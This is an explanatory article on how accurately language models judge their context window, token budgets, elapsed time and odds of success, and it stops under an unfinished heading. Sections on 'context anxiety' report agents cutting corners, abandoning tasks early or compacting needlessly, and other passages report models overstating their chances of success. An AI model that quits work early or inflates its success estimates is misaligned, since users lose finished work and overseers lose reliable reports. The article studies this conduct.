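# How accurately language models know their own computational limits and affordances

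## What a model's self-estimate is and how its accuracy is scored

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which work through a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results, with little human involvement. An agent has to judge, explicitly or implicitly, how much more text it can take in, how much work remains, what its current environment allows it to do, and whether it will succeed. A self-estimate is a model's stated judgement on any of these points.

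*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who wants to hand an error in a login service to a coding agent. The agent opens files, searches the code, edits it and runs tests. Everything it reads or writes takes up room in its context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Anthropic's developer documentation, in *Context windows*, gives a window of one million tokens for most of its current Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. In the coding session simulated in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the standing instructions alone take up 4,200 tokens before the work begins. The agent therefore needs some idea of how much space is left before it opens another large file.

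It also needs to estimate how many tokens the rest of the repair will take. The developer may have set a reasoning budget, a cap on the tokens the model can use for reasoning before it must answer. If the engineer needs the fix before a release this afternoon, the time the repair takes matters too. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real code repositories. The average fix changed 107 lines in four files, and a run could last about 15 minutes.

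The model cannot read or change the repository on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, keeps the history and enforces limits. An affordance is anything the model can do in its present setting, such as run code, search the web or change a file. Affordances can change while the model stays the same. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, one copy of a model could edit files and run tests, while another copy, which estimated the chance of success, could only read. A model that assumed it had the same abilities in both roles would have been wrong in one.

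Much of the research on these judgements began with questions about facts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then give the probability that it was right, called P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. The larger models did well at both, but their probabilities became much less reliable when the last option of a multiple-choice question was replaced with "none of the above". Later work moved from facts to tasks. Kaddour and colleagues turned P(IK) into P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", because fixing a bug depends on a long run of edits, commands and tests rather than a single act of recall. Questions about resources, such as tokens and elapsed time, followed in 2025 and 2026, as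 agents began to work long enough to run out of them.

### Where a self-estimate comes from

The text that a model learns from includes documentation and discussion of earlier language models. This text is necessarily older than the model itself, so it is a poor guide to the model's current limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has one million, so if Sonnet 4.6 repeated its predecessor's figure, it would be off by a factor of five. Training text also conveys which kinds of task are hard in general, and a model can estimate its chances of success fairly well from that alone. Kadavath and colleagues raised the possibility that their own models, trained to predict P(IK), were simply learning how hard a question is for anyone.

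A harness can instead put the answer into the context, so that the model only has to read it. For four of its models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic states the size of the context window in the instructions and adds a line after each tool call, for example that 35,000 of 200,000 tokens have been used and 165,000 remain. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1, do not get these lines, although a developer can give them an explicit budget. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, puts the working directory, the operating system and the names of available tools in the context. Context can also change a model's estimate of whether it will succeed. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) scores rose when they added a document that addressed the question, or a useful hint for a mathematics problem.

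A model can also base its estimate on earlier attempts. An agent that has just failed at two similar repairs has evidence about the third. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that some models use such evidence and others hardly do. This feedback also arrives as text in the context, but unlike a general document, it records what this model did with these tools. A new session starts without it, and compaction, in which the harness replaces part of the history with a summary to free space, may drop it.

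The last possible source is the model's activations, the arrays of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for information in them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some quantity. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted probes to three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations taken after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct better than the models' stated confidence did. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a similar result for the length of the remaining output.

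A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it, as *How Much is Left?* cautions. Probes can also work less well when a model reasons at length. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that activations contain a signal of how far the reasoning has progressed, but that this signal is weaker on longer runs. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted success less well when the model GPT-OSS-20B used high reasoning effort. How a researcher obtains the estimate therefore matters. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that stated percentages and probabilities computed from a model's tokens measure different things, and that models asked to state their confidence in words mostly overstate it.

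### Why a model has no token counter or clock

The software that runs a model has an exact token count, which Anthropic returns to the developer with every response. The model receives this count only if someone writes it into the context. This is because the model computes probabilities for the next token from a sequence of tokens, and no variable in that computation holds the sequence's length.

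A language model does have some information about position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process all input tokens in parallel and so need an extra signal to represent their order. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) describes the common schemes for providing it. One adds a learned vector to each token according to its place in the text. Another, rotary embedding, rotates the vectors that the model compares so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. Neither scheme gives the model a number it can output directly, so it would have to learn in training to turn these signals into one.

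Attention, the step in which a transformer gathers information from earlier tokens, makes this harder. It gives every token a weight, and the weights sum to one, so it computes an average and loses the total. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) illustrates the problem with the strings "10" and "1100". Without information about position, attention produces the same representation for both because each is half ones and half zeros, even though one is twice as long.

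Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, worked out what it takes to recover a count from such averages. The basic task is to count how many times a given token occurs in a text. In one solution, attention picks out the copies of that token, but because the weights sum to one, a count of *x* produces a quantity proportional to 1/*x*, which later layers must invert. To tell neighbouring counts apart, those layers need a width that grows in proportion to the length of the text, because 1/*x* changes very little between large counts. Near 100,000, one more token changes it by about one ten-billionth. Counting is simple when a model has at least as many internal dimensions as there are tokens in its vocabulary, but natural-language vocabularies are usually far larger. The models they tested from Google's Gemini and Gemma families counted well on texts made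 of two symbols and got worse as the vocabulary grew.

These proofs concern exact counts of one token, and estimating length roughly is much less demanding. A model can also learn to count during training even if its design includes no counter. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku internally tracks the number of characters in the current line, which lets it predict line breaks in fixed-width text. A line is much shorter than a context window, however, and in *Context Language Models* (2026), models asked for the length of a long context tended to answer with recurring figures such as 9.8K tokens.

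A model could instead try to estimate the number of tokens from the amount of text. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token. But model families split text into tokens differently, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that two models with the same token limit can hold different amounts of text. The amount also depends on the kind of text, such as an essay or code. A conversion rate learned from documents about one model may therefore not fit another.

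Time is a harder case still. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish a standby state, in which the model waits for input and computes nothing, from an active state, in which it reads and writes. An engineer who replies after ten seconds and one who replies after a weekend leave the same trace unless the message carries a timestamp. The length of the reply is no help, since a person can type ten words slowly or paste ten pages at once. While the model is writing, tokens do track time, roughly according to

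elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

At 0.02 seconds per token, a model takes a minute to generate 3,000 tokens. To estimate elapsed time this way, the model would need a figure for its own speed, which depends on the hardware and how busy that hardware is. Tool calls also take time that the token count doesn't reflect. A test suite that runs for ten minutes may return the same two lines as one that finishes in a second.

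Models can compare generation times. Wang and colleagues showed pairs of responses to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families and their reasoning variants, and asked which response had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, the models were right in 67 to 92 percent of cases. With token counts in the prompt, the range was 93 to 100 percent. Success at this comparison does not imply that a model can say how many minutes have passed. When a decision depends on elapsed time, the model has to be given the time, usually as a timestamp in the context, though *ChronoState* (2026) explores a separate numerical input that bypasses the visible prompt.

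### Estimates before, during and after a task

Estimates of success inform different decisions depending on when they are made. An estimate made before the attempt bears on whether to start, one made during the work on whether to stop or call for help, and one made afterwards on whether to accept the result. Kaddour and colleagues collected all three kinds of estimate for software repairs. Before the work, an agent could read the problem description and the code but run nothing. Agents judged work in progress after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, and another agent examined the finished change. In the login example, where the repair failed, the estimates were 72 percent before any code was written, 78 percent partway through and 92 percent at the end. An agent told to look for bugs still gave 85 percent.

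These estimates came from separate copies of the model that did the repair. In this literature, "self" often means "an agent built on the same model", and the copy that estimates may have different instructions and tools from the copy that does the task.

A model that gives its estimate after answering may base it on checking the answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) therefore asks for the estimate first, so that it reflects whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can verify one. Even then, a reasoning model can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning before it states the estimate. Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero on short tasks to prevent this.

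Later estimates draw on more information, and for question answering they seem to be better. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after an answer was usually somewhat more accurate than confidence stated before it, with the largest gains in mathematics. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite tendency on software repairs, where the earliest estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work, but their differences were not statistically significant. It is therefore safest to report when an estimate was made along with its accuracy.

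### Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination

Scoring requires a set of estimates and outcomes, because a single success or failure can't show whether an estimate of 80 percent was accurate. The simplest measure is overconfidence, the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. A negative value means the model underestimates its success rate.

Calibration, a more demanding measure, is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks to which it gives an 80 percent chance of success, and likewise at every other level. Researchers often summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They group similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

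Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher estimates to tasks it succeeds at than to tasks it fails. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Because only the order of the estimates matters, researchers can test discrimination without numbers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which the model sees two questions and must pick the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

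The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities,

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the estimate for a task, *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *N* is the number of tasks. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose a model estimates its chances on five tasks and only the first and third succeed.

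| Task | Estimate | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | failure | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.8 | success | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | failure | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.7 | failure | 0.49 |

The average estimate is 0.80 and the success rate is 0.40, so overconfidence is 0.40. The AUROC compares the estimate for each success with the estimate for each failure, which makes six pairs. A pair counts as one point if the success has the higher estimate and half a point if the two are equal. Task 1 has the same estimate as task 2 and a higher one than tasks 4 and 5, for 2.5 points. Task 3 has a lower estimate than task 2 and a higher one than tasks 4 and 5, for 2 points. The AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1.84 across the five tasks, so the Brier score is 0.368.

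A model that estimates 0.4 for every task has zero overconfidence and a Brier score of 0.24, both better than the first model's. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its estimates can't help an engineer choose which tasks to delegate. With the first model, she could delegate only the three tasks rated 0.8 or higher, and two of them would succeed.

The first model's main fault, overconfidence, is also easy to correct. Subtracting 0.4 from each estimate removes it without changing the estimates' order, so the AUROC stays the same.

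| Estimates | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.368 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| As stated, minus 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.208 |

A developer can correct a model's general overconfidence from outside the model, but needs a record of past outcomes on similar tasks. An adjustment that keeps the estimates in the same order cannot improve discrimination, which is how well they separate successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues report that a standard statistical correction cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished repairs from 0.42 to 0.01, but the reviews' AUROC, a measure of discrimination, was only 0.58 before the correction.

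Measured results also show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Halfway through the repairs in that study, Claude Opus 4.5 had an overconfidence of only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. Gemini 3 Pro overestimated its chances by 0.58 but ranked the tasks better, with an AUROC of 0.64. These AUROC values are rough, because there were only 100 tasks and each model succeeded on 22 to 35 of them. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), using the share of correct answers as the target. On arithmetic problems, which this training had not included, the model had an excellent AUROC of 0.928 but a mediocre Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training improved the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC rose only to 0.987.

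Brier scores also depend on how often the model succeeds, which makes them awkward to compare between models. Always predicting the model's success rate *r* gives a score of *r*(1 − *r*). For GPT-5.2-Codex, which completed 35 percent of the repairs, that score is 0.23. The model's estimates from reviewing its own finished work scored 0.40, which is worse than this constant guess.

Benchmarks that condense self-knowledge into a single score can also give high scores to a model that doesn't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one minus the expected calibration error, and also a "knowledge boundary" score, which is the share of questions on which a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether it can answer matches whether its answer was correct. A model that gets 80 percent of the questions wrong would get a perfect calibration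 score by stating 20 percent confidence on every question, and a knowledge boundary score of 80 out of 100 by saying "no" to every question.

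## How well models judge their context window

To plan around its context window, a model needs to know how large the window is, how many tokens are already in it, and the length at which its own work starts to get worse, called the effective context window. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the effective window as a softer and often much lower limit than the window itself. It exists because of "context rot", the decline in a model's reasoning as its input grows.

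During a task, the figure that matters most is usually the space left:

space left = size of the window − tokens already used.

A model can misjudge how much space is left in its context window by miscounting the tokens it has used or by being wrong about the window's size. For example, a model that has used 90,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window has 110,000 left. If it counts those tokens correctly but believes the window holds only 100,000, it will act as if it had 10,000 left.

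Copies of the same model can have context windows of different sizes. Anthropic has listed a window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own platform and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a budget of 200,000, 500,000 or one million tokens, depending on the customer's access. A harness can also impose a lower limit, so the model needs to find the current session's limit in its context.

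The effective context window is harder to supply, because it depends on the task as well as the model. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, when it stopped following instructions and couldn't find or copy code in the context. This was one developer's impression of models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, but Anthropic also warns Claude Code users that performance falls as the window fills.

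### Estimating how many tokens are in the context

*Context Language Models* asked three models how many tokens their current context held, using the same 50 inputs of varying length for each, and compared their answers with the length the provider reported. On longer inputs, some answers recurred, such as 6.2K and 9.8K tokens, which the paper suggests may come from token counts the models saw in training. A model that gives the same figure for contexts of different lengths can't use that figure to judge whether another large file will fit.

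GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate them, which would lead it to overestimate the space left in its context window.

In the same study, inserting a correct token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input improved estimates, and the improvement was larger when the count was closer to the question. We would expect this if a model reads the last count it was given and guesses how many tokens follow. Suppose a model's guesses are off by half. On a 40,000-token input without a count, its error is 20,000 tokens. If a count of 30,000 appears three quarters of the way through, the model has to guess only the last 10,000 tokens, and its error falls to 5,000.

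Because of this result, the paper's own harness includes such hints. The harness lets a model edit its context as if it were a file, and models differ in how much they do so. On a benchmark of terminal coding tasks with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made no edits in half of the tasks, and its context typically peaked at 30,200 tokens. The larger Qwen3.6-27B edited nearly twice as often, and its context typically peaked at 17,600 tokens.

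### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the token countdown

Developers can help a model track its context window by showing it a running count of its remaining tokens. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and announced in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* that the model had "built-in context awareness". Anthropic writes the count into the context, and says it trained the model to use these figures to keep working until the very end of a task instead of guessing how much space remained.

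When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached its context limit (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, *Fortune*). Sometimes the model cut corners or left tasks unfinished although it had plenty of space. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though it need not involve any feeling. The company also wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that these wrong estimates were very precise.

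It is unclear why a model with an exact countdown would underestimate the space left. The countdown updates only after a tool call, so it goes out of date while the model writes, but an outdated countdown overstates the space left. Cognition's report also covers only one company's experience with one harness.

The company fixed this by switching on the model's one-million-token window and capping use at 200,000 tokens, after which the shortcuts stopped. The countdown is a likely explanation. After the model has used 180,000 tokens, the countdown shows 20,000 remaining for a 200,000-token window and 820,000 for a one-million-token window, though Devin would still have stopped at 200,000. If the countdown caused the change, the model worked better when the countdown overstated its remaining tokens by 800,000 than when it was accurate.

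Engineers at Anthropic saw the same behaviour while building a harness for coding sessions that last for hours. Compaction did not stop it in Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent carried on from a shortened history. They had to clear the context and start a new agent with a written handoff from the old one, which made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens. The behaviour had largely disappeared in the next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, and they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it was gone. Neither account reports how often either model stopped early.

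Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where possible, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample context left.

By December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* listed only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as having built-in context awareness, although its context windows page had earlier included Sonnet 4.6. For harnesses that compact context automatically, the guide includes a prompt instructing the model not to stop early because of concerns about its token budget. Anthropic was already recommending that wording in October 2025, within weeks of Sonnet 4.5's release. A token count can therefore lead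 a model to make worse decisions even when it improves the model's estimate of its remaining context.

### Context anxiety on the Tower of Hanoi

Reports from developers can't show how common the behaviour is. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Two disks take 3 moves and 12 take 4,095.

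The researchers gave six models 270 problems, 30 at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks. The models had to write every move on its own line. Errors in the providers' interfaces reduced the 1,620 attempts to 1,585. The relevant limit was the output limit, the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one response, rather than the whole context window.

A separate language model then read the reasoning in each attempt and looked for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model being tested gave up for this reason, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong. The table's token counts for 12 disks are calculated from the researchers' figures of about 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

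| Model | Problems solved | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Output limit | Tokens needed for 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 68% | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 74% | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
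| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

The shares have little to do with ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the fewest problems and almost never gave up over length, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved more and gave up often. Sonnet 4.5, which prompted Cognition to coin the term, has the second-lowest share. But answering a puzzle in a single response is very different from working for hours in Devin, and the puzzle prompt contained no countdown.

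To find out whether the models misjudged length, the researchers showed each model its own final answer and asked how many tokens it contained. They divided the estimate by the true count, after limiting the influence of extreme values. In attempts with signs of anxiety, models overestimated by about 24 percent. In the other attempts, they underestimated by 19 percent. (In coding tasks, models mostly underestimate the tokens they will need, as the next section describes.)

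The researchers also estimated how much anxiety was associated with failure, using the regression

accuracy = *α* + *β* × anxiety + model effect + disk effect.

The last two terms control for some models being better than others and larger puzzles being harder. With these controls, *β* was −0.153, so attempts with signs of anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less likely to succeed. When these attempts did succeed, they used about 2,300 (54 percent) more tokens than successful attempts without such signs.

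Igbinedion and colleagues explain these results as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A model overestimates how many tokens the answer needs, concludes that it can't finish, and stops before making a real attempt.

### Whether misjudged length causes the failures

The token estimates are weak evidence for this explanation because the models made them only after answering, whereas a model decides to give up while it is reasoning. The models could see their answers when they estimated the length, and they didn't count the reasoning. A model that had given up might also have estimated the length of the complete list of moves instead of the partial list it wrote, which would produce an overestimate even if it had judged the task correctly.

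In the same study, incorrect answers with signs of anxiety used more tokens than incorrect answers without them. This fits poorly with early quitting, since models that stopped before making a real attempt would be expected to use fewer. A simpler explanation is that some attempts go badly and run long, which leads to both complaints about length and wrong answers. The regression can't rule this out, because it adjusts for the average difficulty of each puzzle size but not for how a particular attempt went. It also assumes that an extra disk makes the puzzle harder by the same amount for every model.

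Some of the complaints about length were correct. Igbinedion and colleagues chose the largest puzzle so that its solution would fit within every model's output limit, but by their own figures a 12-disk solution takes a Claude model about 102,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had room for the moves and about 7,000 tokens of reasoning. Based on the published accuracies, 12-disk problems account for about 35 percent of Sonnet 3.7's failures and 39 percent of Sonnet 4.5's. Even if all of Sonnet 3.7's 12-disk failures were counted as anxiety-driven, excluding them would lower the anxiety-driven share of its failures from 73 to about 59 percent, so a large part of the effect would remain.

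The puzzle had already caused an argument in 2025 over Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. *The Illusion of Thinking* attributed failures on large puzzles to a limit of the models' reasoning, while critics replied that the models were declining to write out extremely long solutions. Igbinedion and colleagues try to separate these two kinds of failure with their classification, which therefore depends heavily on how well the detector works.

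The detector, a panel of six language models, is only moderately reliable. Three people labelled 50 reasoning traces using the same instructions and agreed with one another at 0.48 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel agreed with the human consensus at 0.42. It flagged 21 percent of the traces that people considered free of anxiety and missed 20 percent of those in which people saw it. These error rates exceed the entire anxiety-driven share for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the order of the models at the bottom of the table may mean little. The gap between 5 and 73 percent is too wide for such errors to explain.

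Random labelling errors would tend to hide a link between anxiety and accuracy, so the true gap could be larger than 15 points. But if the detector is more likely to flag long attempts in which the model struggles, its errors would exaggerate the link. The study also gives Sonnet 3.7 an accuracy of 0.98 on five disks, which doesn't fit a set of 30 problems, because 29 correct answers would give 0.967 and 30 would give 1.

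A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles, gave mixed support. Attempts with signs of anxiety were again much less accurate. But correct answers with such signs were shorter than those without, whereas on the Tower of Hanoi they were 54 percent longer. The longest path needed only 24 moves, and the prompt asked for a single direction per move, so the full answer was far below any model's limit and complaints about length were plainly mistaken.

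### What fine-tuning changed

Reducing anxiety and then measuring accuracy tests cause better than a correlation does. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on reasoning from correct Tower of Hanoi solutions by several models, some of them stronger. They kept only solutions in which the detector found no anxiety. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without this filter. The main test used grid problems and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with odd numbers of disks. Both copies had trained only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and had seen no grid problems.

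| Task | Before training | Trained on filtered reasoning | Trained on all correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training lowered the detected rate of anxiety from 28 to 12 percent on five disks and from 63 to 34 percent on seven. The trained model also reasoned for longer, using up to 38,000 tokens even when its answer was wrong.

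Accuracy on the puzzle hardly changed. With 30 problems per row, the model went from 23 to 25 correct answers on five disks and from 1 to 2 on seven. If anxiety had been the main obstacle at seven disks, removing it from about nine of the 30 attempts should have produced several more solutions. Most of those attempts seem to have failed for other reasons.

The control, a copy trained on unfiltered reasoning, dropped from 23 correct answers to 14 on the five-disk problems, so it matters whether the training examples contain complaints about length. The filtered copy made its largest gain on the 5 × 5 grid, from 1 correct answer to 9, but the control reached 7 there, so most of that gain came from training on correct reasoning of any kind. The experiment shows that developers can train away much of the tendency to complain about length, but it offers little evidence that doing so helps a model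 solve many more problems.

### When models choose when to compact

A model whose context window is filling up can give up or, with the right tools, compact its history and carry on. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, examined how GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 use the second option. The models worked in NVIDIA's open-source harness, NOOA, on 90 questions about US government finances, which required searching a large collection of documents, and on 22 machine learning competitions. The researchers varied the context limit from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens to imitate tasks of different lengths.

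In one setup, the harness summarised older history automatically once the context was 80 percent full, and kept the instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. In the other, the model could replace any part of its history with a summary and retrieve the original later. It received a live indicator of how full the context was, an instruction to consider compacting only at 85 percent, and a warning near the limit. The study therefore tests what models do with an accurate usage figure, not whether they can estimate one.

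GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most from managing its own context. With 32,000 tokens of context, it answered 56 percent of the document questions correctly, compared with 21 percent when the harness managed the context. Part of this gap may come from the harness's fixed rule, because ten recent events can fill much of a small context when some are long documents. Kimi K3 scored about the same under both arrangements at that size (43 and 41 percent), but it processed 41 percent fewer input tokens when it managed its own context. The advantage of self-management shrank as the limit grew, and on the machine learning competitions it was small and appeared only at the tightest limits.

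GPT-6.1 Sol also compacted more heavily than the others. Its next request after a compaction was typically 3.7 times smaller, compared with 2.1 times for Kimi K3, 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. It retrieved archived material after 19 percent of its compactions, so it sometimes removed text it still needed and later recovered it.

Claude Opus 5.5 could make room by compacting its context but did so in only 4 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the other three models. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, it usually responded to the first warning by giving an answer, while the others mostly compacted and continued. It scored below the automatic arrangement at smaller limits, but the scores converged as the limit grew. Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish in a similar way in Devin, but in Opus 5.5's case the context really was nearly full.

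### Early compaction and the effective context window

The timing instruction mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed the advice to wait until 85 percent, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from 84 to 29 percent of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83 to 40 percent of a 256,000-token budget. Opus 5.5 had almost never compacted with the instruction, but it did so regularly without it. At 128,000 tokens, its median first compaction came when the context was only 16 percent full, with more than 100,000 tokens left. GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive to the change.

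Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but it differs from what Cognition described. If the usage indicator was still in view, a model compacting at 16 percent had no reason to believe it was running out of tokens. The researchers suggest that training may be the cause, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could keep its context short regardless of how much space it estimates is left.

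Compacting early could also be sensible if a model's work deteriorates well before the window is full. However, summaries lose information. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in a context, told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only ask whether a given item had been present, and found that the answers after compaction were close to random guessing. NOOA reduces this problem by archiving what it removes, but the model still has to detect that it needs the missing text.

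Scores give a rough indication of whether early compaction was a mistake. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than under the automatic arrangement. They probably compacted too soon, although 8 points on 90 questions is only about seven answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change, so the scores provide no evidence that Opus 5.5's first compaction at 16 percent was worse than waiting, even though it looks extreme.

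## How well models predict the tokens a task will take

An agent deciding whether to compact its context, run another round of tests or take on a job needs to know how much work and how much context space are left. Its users have a more direct interest, because they usually pay by the token and learn the price only when the work is over. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents repairing software used about 3,500 times as many tokens as models answering a single coding question.

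### Why an agent's token use is hard to foresee

An agent works in rounds. Each round adds the model's output and a tool result to the context, and in the next round the model reads all of it again. If the context starts with *L* tokens and each round adds *g*, then *n* rounds take

input tokens = *nL* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 per round and rereads everything each round will take in 580,000 tokens over 20 rounds and 1.96 million over 40. If it expects 20 rounds and needs 40, it will underestimate its input by about 70 percent, even if its other estimates are right. Providers charge much less for text cached from an earlier round, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached text was still the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's repairs.

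The number of rounds depends on what the tools return. A failing test can send the agent back to search the code again, and the agent can't know this before it runs the test. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. For the same model and task, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. In the runs that used more tokens, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files, with little or no gain in accuracy. This spread limits how accurate any single forecast can be, since one run of a task may take one million tokens and another two million.

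A task's apparent difficulty also predicts its token use poorly. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each repair. These estimates correlated only weakly with the agents' token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

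A forecast also has to be specific to the model, because on the same tasks Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The differences were larger when models failed. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while GPT-5 used under half a million more. A model that can't tell whether it will succeed will therefore also struggle to predict how many tokens it will use.

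The number of tokens a task takes depends as much on the harness as on the model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model averaged 0.35 million tokens per task in the harness OpenCode and 1.69 million in Claude Code, with each kind of token weighted by its price. Even with perfect information about its own habits, a model could not predict how many tokens a task would take in an unfamiliar harness.

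### Forecasts made before the work

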